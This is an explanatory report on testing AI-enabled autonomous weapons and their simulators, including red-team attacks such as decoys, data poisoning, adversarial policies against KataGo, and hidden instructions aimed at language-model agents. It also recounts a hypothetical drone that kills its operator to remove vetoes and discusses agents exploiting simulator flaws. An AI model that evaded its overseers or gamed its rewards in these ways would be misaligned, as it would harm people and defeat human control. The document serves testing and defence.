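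The method suits aircraft because engineers can use radar recordings of real flights to estimate how pilots manoeuvre. Testers of the munition could model gusts and camera noise in a similar way, but they have no recordings from which to estimate how vehicles and civilians will move in a future war. If the estimated probabilities are wrong, the search still finds failures but ranks their likelihood wrongly.

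The most likely path to failure may also account for only a small share of the total risk. Suppose the program reports a path with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while 5,000 other paths to failure have a probability of 1 in a million each. Together, the others have a probability of 0.5 percent, which is 500 times that of the reported path.

### Looking for the boundary where behaviour changes

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help naval test ranges choose a few live trials for unmanned underwater vehicles. RAPT looks for "performance boundaries", places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017, *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*). In one simulated mission, moving an obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79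 on the map's scale made the difference between a collision and a safe decision to turn back.

The tester first specifies which factors may vary and how to score a mission. RAPT then simulates a batch of scenarios and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of scenarios it hasn't run. It chooses new scenarios where the model predicts abrupt changes in score, but avoids those too similar to ones it has already run. When it reaches its simulation limit, it groups the results by type of outcome and pairs each scenario with a close neighbour that ended differently. These boundary pairs are the candidates for live trials.

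The 2017 version of the search covered nearly the whole boundary on mathematical test functions with known boundaries, using fewer than half the samples that an evenly spread design needed. Moving from two factors to three greatly increased the number of samples needed, and Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't eliminate this growth. A classifier's boundary may also be far more irregular than those of the test functions.

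Randomness makes it harder to find the boundaries between success and failure. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019), the simulated vehicle's estimate of its own position drifted, so the same scenario could succeed on one run and fail on the next. As the drift increased, the boundaries widened until the tool classified the whole space as boundary. With enough noise, the adaptive search did no better than sampling scenarios evenly. Replacing pass or fail with continuous measures, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, kept the boundaries sharp. But they described the vehicle's decisions, which were stable. Its poor navigation still took it into forbidden areas, so a tester who reported only the decisions would make the vehicle look safer than it was.

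The results also depend on the measures the tester chooses. Mullins and colleagues found that each measure can reveal a different kind of boundary, but that adding measures spreads the search more thinly. If the tester scored the munition only on whether it hit or missed a tank, the scores would not reflect what happened to ambulances.

RAPT's developers tried its recommendations on real hardware in November 2017, at a naval test range in Keyport, Washington. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) reports that they generated 150,000 scenarios with 13 factors, of which about 123,000 ran successfully. They could make only 24 runs in the water and chose five boundary pairs. Before the trial, they simulated 2,000 small variations on each chosen scenario and found further boundaries close to three of the five pairs, despite the size of the original search.

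In the water, the tide data had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulated speed. Two of the five pairs of scenarios still behaved as predicted, although bad weather limited one to a single run. One of these two pairs confirmed a real fault, in which the vehicle failed to give up on a waypoint too close to a forbidden area and drove into the area. A third pair showed the predicted decision but followed a different route afterwards. In the other two pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary, and the change in behaviour appeared only after the team switched to adjusted versions.

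Mullins describes this as the first use of search-based methods to generate field tests. The trial is good evidence that a search can find faults worth checking on real hardware, but weaker evidence about weapons that recognise their targets. The vehicle had no sonar, so the team simulated its obstacle detection even during the runs in the water. The trial therefore tested decisions about routes, fuel and time, and left out the perception errors that matter most for the munition.

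The developers also left out things a weapons tester would want to keep. They removed three small obstacles from the scenario space because they didn't change the vehicle's behaviour often enough to justify six more factors. That is sensible when looking for common failures but risky when looking for rare ones. They also set aside boundaries caused by unpredictable software faults, because testing them properly in the water would have taken too long.

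The vehicle broke a safety rule in 57 percent of the simulated missions. This percentage does not estimate how often it would fail in real missions, because the team directed 120,000 of the 150,000 scenarios towards conditions close to those where its behaviour changed. The other 30,000 were spread more widely, but over ranges the team had chosen, so they did not follow the frequencies of real missions either. Estimating a failure rate from such results would require weighting them, as in importance sampling.

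The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends boundary searches for deciding where to run real-world trials, provided that the simulation represents the system well enough. It lists both RAPT and BEAST Mode (Boundary Exploration through Adaptive Sampling Techniques), a tool for the statistics package JMP. Like RAPT, BEAST Mode uses earlier results to decide where to sample next.

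In research on driverless cars, *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) points out that other search tools discard driving environments in which the car succeeds, although these may contain conditions in which it would fail. The paper's tool, GenBo, starts from these environments and looks for pairs of nearly identical situations, one in which the car behaves correctly and one in which it misbehaves. If a weapon passes most of its tests, a tool that discards successes would discard most of the evidence.

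### From a found failure to a retest

Suppose the munition's testers choose falsification and let the program vary the height of the sun, the wetness of the ground, the angle of a recovery truck's crane and how much of the truck is hidden. All the numbers in this example are invented. The smallest margin in 200 random scenarios is 0.21. The program continues searching from the worst of them and, after 1,400 simulations, finds a scenario with a margin of −0.04, in which the munition gives the truck a score of 0.94 and dives on it. The sun is 11 degrees above the horizon, the ground is wet, the crane is nearly horizontal and a bush hides a third of the cab.

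The testers repeat the scenario 100 times with different camera noise, and the munition attacks in 62 of them, so the failure doesn't depend on one particular noise pattern. Then they change one condition at a time to see which ones affect how often it attacks.

| Change to the failing scenario | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | −0.04 |
| Sun raised to 40 degrees | 0.19 |
| Ground dry | 0.08 |
| Crane raised to 45 degrees | 0.37 |
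| Bush removed | −0.02 |

The bush makes little difference, but the failure occurs only when the other three conditions are present. The testers park a real recovery truck on wet ground in low sun and fly a munition without a warhead over it. The munition dives in five of ten flights. The maker's engineers then check the training pictures and find no recovery trucks with lowered cranes.

The maker adds pictures of recovery trucks to the training set. It also programs the munition to look again before diving, from at least 40 degrees further round its circle, because a crane that resembles a gun barrel from one direction seldom does from another. The buyer could instead forbid release in low sun, but then the commander could not use the munition for part of every morning and evening.

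The retest begins with the original scenario and 500 variations on it. The testers have withheld half of the failing scenarios from the maker, because a classifier can learn to recognise particular pictures of a truck without learning anything general about cranes. The new version attacks the truck in none of them. The testers then run the whole search again from new starting points, since a repair can move a failure elsewhere. This comparison is easier in simulation than in flight. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, which describes a robotics centre's tool for finding faults that field tests are unlikely to reveal, notes that testers usually can't control or repeat field conditions.

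The new search finds no failure in 20,000 simulations. But when the testers repeat the original recognition test, the munition recognises only 93 percent of listed vehicles, down from 97 percent and below the 95 percent in the specification. Some tanks drive behind cover before the munition completes its second look. The maker reduces the angle to 25 degrees, which raises recognition to 96 percent. Because the munition has changed again, the testers repeat the search and the 500 variations.

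To find faults that a repair has introduced, testers can also run the old and new versions in the same scenarios and look for cases where only the new one fails. Lee and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to search for such cases. The method misses any fault that both versions share.

### When a search finds nothing

The 20,000 simulations without a failure are encouraging but don't prove that the munition is safe. If the program had chosen scenarios at random, and failures occupied one part in 100,000 of the space, it would have had an 82 percent chance of missing them all. A guided search may do much better, or it may do worse if the margin leads it away from the failures. Testers can't calculate its chance of missing them without already knowing how the margin varies near the failures.

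Conditions that make up a small share of the space can also occur on a large share of flights, for example if a war puts recovery trucks with lowered cranes beside every damaged tank.

The buyer can roughly judge how good a search is by planting faults. An independent team could make 20 altered copies of the classifier, each with an added weakness, and give them to the testers without saying what the weaknesses are. A search that finds 17 deserves more trust than one that finds four. But people tend to plant the kinds of fault they can imagine, and the remaining natural faults may be harder to find.

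Search tools developed for civilian vehicles need a similar check before armed forces rely on them. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that testing methods proven in civilian industries still need validation in contested conditions. It proposes establishing adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027 and an open robustness benchmark between 2027 and 2029. A shared benchmark would let buyers compare search tools on the same systems. It would also give developers a reason to tune their tools to the faults it contains, so buyers would still want to test the tools on faults they had planted themselves.

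## When a simulated test counts as evidence

After the munition was repaired, testers ran 20,000 simulations, which would have taken five and a half years as real flights at ten a day. Testers also simulate because they cannot fill a road with families to see what the munition does, and because an enemy can watch a live trial from orbit and learn which decoys work. Some scenarios are too large to stage. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that the F-35 fighter's testers needed a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, for scenarios with more threats than they could reproduce in the open air. The results informed the decision on full-rate production.

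The same office describes checking simulations against live data as a critical need. Without that check, a simulated success shows only how the weapon behaves inside the simulator.

### From software to live firing

Testing usually starts with software alone. The munition's program runs on an ordinary computer and receives artificial pictures, so testers can run thousands of cases overnight and find faults in its decisions.

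In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the program runs on the munition's own computer, but its inputs are still artificial. This exposes faults in timing, memory and wiring. If the onboard processor takes half a second to analyse a picture that a desktop machine handles at once, the munition may dive at a place the truck has already left. Testers can feed the pictures straight into the computer, or show them on a screen in front of the real camera to test the lens and sensor as well.

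Mixed trials fly the real weapon and simulate part of what it reacts to. Engineers call them live, virtual and constructive. Live means real people operating real equipment, virtual means real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive means both are simulated. Mixed trials add wind, vibration and real aerodynamics. Live firing adds the warhead and the target, but each shot uses up a munition.

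A trial that mixes real and simulated parts can leave out the part that worries the buyer. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that an uncrewed jet fired a real AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert at a digital target. Such a shot can show whether the missile leaves the weapons bay cleanly, but not whether its radar would find a real aircraft, because a digital target doesn't reflect radar. Similarly, flying a munition over an empty field while its computer receives pictures of trucks tests its wings and battery much more than its ability to recognise a truck.

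### Validating a simulator for a stated use

A simulator may predict some quantities well and others badly, so testers validate it for a stated use. They choose the quantities that matter for that use, run matched live and simulated trials, and check whether the results differ by more than a tolerance set in advance. They then limit their claims to the conditions they checked.

Suppose the testers want to know how dust affects the munition's camera. The numbers here are invented. The testers record the share of tanks the munition recognises and the highest score it gives a truck during each pass, because it dives when a score reaches 0.90. They measure dust by the share of light lost between the vehicle and the camera. At each of three dust levels, they fly 400 passes over tanks and 400 over trucks, then recreate every pass in the simulator. The tolerance is 5 percentage points for recognition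 and 0.05 for the average truck score, because smaller errors would not change the buyer's decision.

| Light lost to dust | Tanks recognised, live | Tanks recognised, simulated | Average top truck score, live | Average top truck score, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 97% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 91% | 93% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 78% | 86% | 0.52 | 0.25 |

With 30 percent of the light lost, the simulated and real recognition rates differ by 2 points. The sampling error on 400 independent flights is about 2.8 points either way, so the true difference is probably below 5 points and the simulator passes. With 100 flights, the sampling error would be 5.6 points, and the true difference could plausibly be almost 8. Testers who accept a simulator because they found no clear difference may have made too few flights to detect one.

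In dust, the simulator is less reliable for trucks than for tanks. It covers the whole picture with an even haze, but a real truck trails a plume that hides its wheels and makes it look more like a tracked vehicle. The simulator is therefore valid for tank recognition up to 30 percent light loss, but for mistakes about trucks only up to 10 percent. These limits apply only to the vehicles, soil and camera in the trials. If the earlier search simulated dust above 10 percent light loss, finding no failures there is weak evidence about trucks.

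The engineers can add plumes to the simulator, but they then need new flights to check it. If they adjust the simulator until it matches 1,200 truck passes, its agreement with those passes doesn't show that it can predict others.

Rare failures are much harder to validate than averages. Suppose the simulated munition attacks the wrong thing in 0.2 percent of flights, and the buyer wants to know that the live rate is no more than half a percentage point higher. Showing that the live rate is below 0.7 percent takes 427 live flights without a wrong attack. Showing directly that it is below 1 percent takes only 299, so the simulator has not reduced the number of live flights needed. Testers can instead compare simulated and live scores, since every flight produces one, but they must then assume that a simulator that gets typical scores right also gets extreme ones right. This is difficult to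 check because live flights seldom produce extreme scores.

### The X-62A, from simulation to flight

The best-documented attempt to move learned control from a simulator to a combat aircraft uses the US Air Force's X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. AI agents can fly it, choosing its manoeuvres while a safety pilot on board stands ready to disconnect them.

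AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, in 12 flights against simulated opponents. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reports that the flights tested software from four developers and had no major problems, but that there were "some differences" from the simulated results. In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights.

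Kohler also reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, engineers in the 2022 campaign could switch algorithms in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours. This is an excellent way to find and fix faults. But the 21 flights were not 21 trials of one program, so they support only a weak claim about the reliability of the final version.

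*Autonomy for the World*, by the developer Shield AI, explains that the company's agents had to win more than 90 percent of offensive matches and lose fewer than 10 percent of defensive ones to be ready for live flight. In early flights, pilots nevertheless found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, a problem the engineers could not have identified from the win rate alone. The pilots suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance, the engineers added it to the training, and the company reports an immediate improvement.

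Another gap came from a simplified model of the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a program that overrides dangerous commands. In September 2024, a human pilot on the X-62A tried to break the program's limits in 14 tests. When the program capped the load on the aircraft at 4 g, the measured load briefly exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft's actuators behave in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues counted all 14 tests as successes, and suggest adding a safety margin to the commanded load or using a better actuator model. Whether such a small excess breaks the limit should depend on a tolerance written before the flight.

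In 2025, students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained AI agents to evade missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real flight would fall within the variation. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five went on to about half a dozen live flights, in which they dodged a simulated missile. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" from over 100 test points. Before relying on that claim, a buyer would need to see how far the live manoeuvres differed from the simulated ones, and how much difference the team had agreed to accept.

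None of these flights tested whether an agent could find a target with a real sensor. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that the X-62A lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed the lack of real sensors in April 2026, when an agent used live infrared data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. People had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* explains, but this time the AI did so itself. That is an advance, although following one jet in the air is an easier recognition task than telling tanks from trucks on the ground.

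AI agents have since flown a standard F-16 fitted with a control kit. DARPA (2026) quotes the programme's manager as saying that many hard questions remain about how combat AI will perform in war and whether people can trust it.

Live flight can also expose errors in basic engineering. In April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* (Ryan) reports that the aircraft's maker traced the crash to an error in the autopilot's calculation of weight and centre of gravity. A simulator that takes its figures from the same calculation will repeat the error instead of revealing it.

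### Where matched trials run out

Dust is fairly easy to validate, because testers can measure it and raise more of it. Artificial pictures are harder, because nobody knows in advance which details the classifier uses. If it relies on churned earth and the simulator draws smooth ground, the munition may miss simulated tanks that it would recognise in the field. If the simulator draws every tank track with the same unnaturally regular pattern, the munition may do better in simulation than in flight. Testers can photograph real scenes, rebuild them in the simulator and compare the classifier's scores on each pair. They can also train a separate program to sort real pictures from artificial ones. If the program succeeds easily, the pictures still differ, though not necessarily in a way that affects the munition.

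Civilian behaviour is harder still to simulate. A simulated driver might keep to the road and flee from explosions, but real people also drive towards an explosion to fetch the wounded, tow away wrecks or shelter beside a parked tank. Testers can't run the matched live trial because it would put civilians under fire. They can draw scenarios from footage of an earlier war, but can't use it to tell how often those scenarios will occur in the next one.

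A system trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's faults, because training rewards whatever works there, including tricks that would fail elsewhere. During one Have Remy flight, to go left, the agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float in their seats. The manoeuvre may be a good one that pilots avoid because it is unpleasant, or it may work only because of a flaw in the simulated missile. The live flight showed that the aircraft could fly the manoeuvre, but not which explanation is right, because the missile was simulated there too.

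Engineers can look for such tricks by testing the agent in a second simulator, built by another team. A tactic that works in only one of them deserves suspicion.

### Shared simulators and more live trials

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each programme stops building its own from scratch. These could include shared models of the environment, friendly forces and enemy threats. For the munition, one well-checked dust model would be better than five hasty ones, but the buyer would still need live checks. If the shared model had the false haze, every weapon tested with it would benefit from the same error, and makers could tune their weapons to the model, as they could to a shared benchmark.

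CNAS also warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and wants programme offices to keep revising them with testers and operators. This fits Shield AI's experience, in which pilots noticed a problem that the engineers could then correct. CNAS also recommends contracts that require makers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't overlook any.

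CNAS argues that safety policies for live testing should reflect the different risk to human life when an aircraft has no crew. Shield AI's flights with people aboard had to stop if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. A small munition without a warhead could fly much riskier trials, and more live flights would reduce reliance on the simulator. People on the ground would still need protection in case the munition dives on the wrong vehicle.

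### The drone that never attacked its operator

In June 2023, the *Guardian* reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Colonel Tucker Hamilton, its chief of AI test and operations and the source of the account, explained that he had been describing a thought experiment. In his scenario, the drone earned points for destroying air defences, but its operator could veto attacks, so it killed the operator. When told not to do that, it destroyed the control tower that relayed the veto. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, notes that critics continued to cite the story after the denial as a reason for new international law.

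The story was not evidence about how any weapon behaves, because there was no software and nothing was run. It did contain a reasonable hypothesis, that training which rewards only kills will also reward removing whatever prevents them. Testers could examine this hypothesis in a simulator.

Wood argues that if the simulation had been real, testers would have found a fault in a system under development, which is the purpose of testing. He adds that public outrage at such findings encourages developers to hide them. He is right about the incentive, but finding a fault makes a weapon safer only if someone fixes the fault and tests the weapon again.

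A result in which the drone never attacks its operator would be just as easy to misread. Even 10,000 such simulations would show nothing if the simulator didn't include the operator as something the drone could hit. To interpret either result, a reader would need to know the software version, the scoring rule, the number of runs and what the simulated drone could attack.

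## Testing against an opponent who adapts

An enemy, unlike bad weather, looks for the munition's weaknesses. He can watch what it attacks, recover an unexploded munition, and change his tactics once the maker has repaired a fault. Testing against such an enemy requires a different measure of failure and a red team, a group of testers who play the enemy.

### From an average to a maximum

Ordinary trials estimate an average over situations. With *P*(*x*) again the probability of meeting situation *x* in use, and *f*(*x*) now the probability that the munition attacks the wrong thing there, the average is

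*R* = Σ *P*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

An enemy changes the situation. Write *a*(*x*) for what situation *x* becomes after he takes some action *a*, such as putting out decoys, and *A*(*B*) for all the actions he can manage within a budget *B*. The failure rate he can cause is

*R*(*B*) = the largest value of Σ *P*(*x*) × *f*(*a*(*x*)), over all actions *a* in *A*(*B*)

The opponent can choose to do nothing, so *R*(*B*) is never below the ordinary average. A bigger budget only adds options, so *R*(*B*) never falls as *B* grows. The budget covers what he knows about the munition, whether he can examine or run a copy, and how much time, money and computing he can spend. Without a limit on the budget, the buyer learns very little from the maximum, because an opponent with unlimited access could replace the program.

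Suppose, using invented numbers, that the munition attacks the wrong thing in 0.3 percent of flights if the enemy does nothing, 2 percent if they hang netting, 4 percent if they make smoke and 60 percent if they build plywood tanks with stoves inside. Testers who gave each case the same number of flights would report an average of about 17 percent. But the enemy will read the same results and build plywood tanks, so the rate in combat would be closer to 60 percent.

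The order of moves also matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the maker has time for one of two repairs and the enemy can use two kinds of decoy.

| Repair | Wrong attacks with heated decoys | Wrong attacks with moving decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Better check of heat | 2% | 50% |
| Better check of movement | 30% | 5% |

Testers who have only seen heated decoys will prefer the first repair. But an enemy who finds out about it will switch to moving decoys and succeed half the time, whereas he can succeed at most 30 percent of the time against the second repair. The buyer should therefore judge each repair by its worst column. The red team has to find the attacks that belong in the columns, and it will never find all of them. If an attack works, *R*(*B*) is at least as high as that attack's success rate, but failing to find one that works doesn't prove that *R*(*B*) is low.

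### The routes a red team has to cover

An opponent's most obvious option is to deceive the sensors. Decoys, camouflage and printed patterns change what the camera receives without altering the software. The red team should try both to hide tanks and to make other things look like tanks, since an attack on a false target can kill bystanders.

An enemy can jam a munition's navigation and communications or feed them false signals. A munition that has the wrong position may leave the area in which the commander allowed it to attack. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an uncrewed aircraft whose collision avoidance keeps taking over because an attacker makes it detect nearby objects that don't exist. They also call for research on resisting attacks that deliberately trigger fail-safes.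 A munition that abandons its mission whenever it detects something unusual is safer for civilians, but an enemy can defeat it by creating unusual conditions. The red team should therefore count abandoned missions as well as wrong attacks.

An enemy can also sabotage the munition during development, by adding altered pictures to the training set or tampering with a component that the maker buys. The classifier may then make a mistake only when a certain marking is in view, so trials without the marking will look normal. The red team can plant harmless changes in a copy of the training data and see whether the maker's checks catch them.

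Cyber intrusion can bypass the classifier. An intruder who changes the list of vehicle types on a ground station can make a munition attack the wrong vehicles even if its classifier makes no errors.

Some of the best tactics need no technology. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA robot that engineers trained for six days to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them because it had learned what walking people look like. Since its repair, the invented munition has taken a second look, which a tank crew could similarly exploit by driving behind cover after the first.

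The US Department of Defense already requires some of this. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) says that live-fire evaluation of AI-enabled systems, which covers their survivability and lethality, must include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation (querying a system to learn about it), evasion (deceiving it) and extraction. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature.

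### How to run the attacks

The red team starts with a threat model, a written statement of what the enemy wants, knows, can obtain and can spend. Engineers distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker can read the program's internal weights. With gray-box access, he can run the program on any input but can't read the weights. With black-box access, he sees only the program's behaviour. It would be rash to assume that an enemy will have only black-box access to a munition for long, because some fuzes fail and any dud that lands intact may give him a copy of the program.

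The threat model should also exclude conditions that cannot occur. Haugh and colleagues say, for example, that users can tolerate a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40°C.

The red team should consist of people who didn't build the munition and who gain nothing if it passes. It needs camouflage specialists, electronic-warfare operators and infantry as well as programmers. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to give operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, so a red team doesn't have to work them out. The department also requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see.

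Each round begins with a frozen version of the munition. The team can run much of the search for attacks in simulation. Haugh and colleagues suggest making the test environment a "thinking adversary", in which a learning program chooses conditions to defeat the weapon while the weapon learns to cope. The team then builds the most promising attacks on a test range. If it tries 30 decoys in five flights each, one may score best by chance, so the team must test that decoy again in new flights.

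After the maker repairs the munition, the team attacks it again, this time knowing about the repair. The testers also replay the old attacks and repeat the ordinary recognition test, as they do after any repair.

Before the first round, the buyer writes down the budget for each round, the success rate that the munition must keep attackers below, the maximum number of rounds and what happens if the munition still fails. Otherwise the maker can keep asking for another round until a tired team of attackers happens to do badly. The attackers in the last round should be people who took no part in the earlier ones. The final report shows how the attackers' success rate varied with their effort, and separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of using it. Research on the game of Go shows why the two can differ so much.

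### Nine rounds against a Go program

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. It plays far better than human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used gray-box access to KataGo to train a second program to beat a frozen copy of it. The attacker played ordinary legal moves and learned only from its own turns.

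The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, after using 0.13 percent as much computing as was used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could change the result, and the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

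The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version and got a completely different attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker still lost to human amateurs, because it had learned to exploit KataGo's weakness but had learned very little Go.

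Finding this attack took 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. But a Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Similarly, even if an enemy's laboratory needs months to find a trick that defeats an autonomous weapon, its soldiers may be able to learn it in an afternoon.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 a new version won all 50 test games against the original attack, although it examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version of KataGo, which now examined 4,096 positions per move.

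In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried harder to defend KataGo, but new attacks beat all three versions they tested. The first was KataGo after more of its own training. The second went through nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, the defender trained until it stopped improving, playing 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained again. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original design was causing the weakness.

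| Defence | Attack | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 14% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | A new trick without a ring | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | under 5% | 512 | 81% |

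The defender from the ninth round beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A buyer who looked only at those games would have concluded that the repairs had worked. But the fresh attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, still found a new kind of ring. The rings look much the same to a human player and are equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one kind did not carry over well to the next.

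The amount of computation allowed to each side can change which side wins. The web page *Iterated adversarial training* reports that the fresh attacker's wins fell from 81 to 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, another attack won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move and 27 percent at 65,536. A report that gave only one of these figures could make KataGo look weak or strong, depending on the figure chosen. KataGo can compute for longer before a tournament move, but a munition with a small battery and a moving target can't.

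KataGo's resistance to these attacks had not improved much by 2025. Its developer added positions from two of the newer attacks to its training in February 2024, but another ring attack won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version when it searched 65,536 positions per move. In the peer-reviewed version of their study, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) still concluded that none of the three defences withstood adaptive attackers. KataGo gained support for transformer networks in 2026, but the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that this alone will remove the weakness.

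A repair that stops one attack may fail against the next, because an attacker needs only one undefended route. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of mathematically certified defences, describes this cycle in image recognition. Researchers countered one-step attacks, others devised multi-step attacks, and a defence against those also failed.

But repairs do make attacks harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go research, reports that finding the new attacks took more computing than attacking an undefended KataGo. In a war, a repair that delays the enemy by three months may be well worth having. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks on KataGo require too much computing to be practical, but later results have not supported that so far.

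The other answer is to rely less on recognising tricks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences for language-model agents, programs that read documents and use software tools, against attackers who hide instructions in the documents. Training a detector on these attacks doesn't stop them, because the attacker rewrites the text until it passes. The most robust defences limited where the inputs to each tool could come from, whatever the text contained. The nearest equivalent for a munition is a hard limit on where it may attack and for how long. A good decoy can still fool the munition inside that area, but can't make it attack a town 20 kilometres away unless the enemy can also falsify the munition's position data.

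### Do attacks on cameras survive outdoors?

An attacker in Go can choose the exact position of each stone, but an attacker using a printed pattern against a munition has less control over what the camera sees. The camera views the pattern through haze and at an angle, and both the camera and the pattern may be moving. Many laboratory attacks fail in such conditions. Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth argued in 2017 that there was no need to worry about altered stop signs in front of driverless cars. The alterations worked at some distances and angles, but a moving camera sees the sign from many others.

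In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues tested printed posters and stickers meant to keep object detectors from detecting a stop sign. They designed the patterns against one detector, YOLOv2, which missed the sign in over 85 percent of video frames indoors. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5 percent of frames with the poster and 63.5 percent with the stickers. They also tested the poster on another detector, Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9 percent of frames indoors and 40.2 percent outdoors. The attack was considerably weaker outdoors, especially against the detector it was not designed for, but it still had a large effect.

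Attackers can also design attacks that work in bad conditions. Athalye and colleagues (2018) optimised the surface of a 3D-printed turtle to fool a standard image classifier across many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions, rather than in a single picture. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 percent of their photographs.

None of these percentages measures how often a munition would attack the wrong thing. A munition that combines several seconds of video might recover from a few bad frames, or might dive after a few in a row. To find out, the red team has to count dives in flight with the real camera. The buyer also shouldn't be too reassured that printed patterns are fragile, because a plywood tank doesn't depend on precise colours and can work in any weather in which a real tank is visible.

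### GARD, SABER and the limits of known tactics

DARPA began its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. It aimed to explain why learned systems are vulnerable, develop defences against broad classes of attack rather than single attacks, and find a sound way to test those defences. Its most usable results are testing tools. The programme produced Armory, software that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, and further developed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started.

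GARD also supported APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed attack patterns in public places, with natural variation in distance, light and angle. The researchers found it hard to keep a pattern effective in such uncontrolled settings, but some patterns still produced the false detection their designers wanted, occasionally even in detectors the designers had no access to. In 2024 DARPA was passing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Guaranteed robustness, which the programme was named for, remains a research goal.

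After the toolbox has been tested, the weapons themselves still need testing. In 2025 DARPA started another programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to build a red team that can assess autonomous ground and air systems close to fielding. The team is to combine physical deception, electronic warfare and cyber attacks with attacks on the AI itself. This is the right combination, because an enemy won't limit itself to one kind of attack. DARPA has published these aims, but the attacks' success rates against military systems will probably stay secret.

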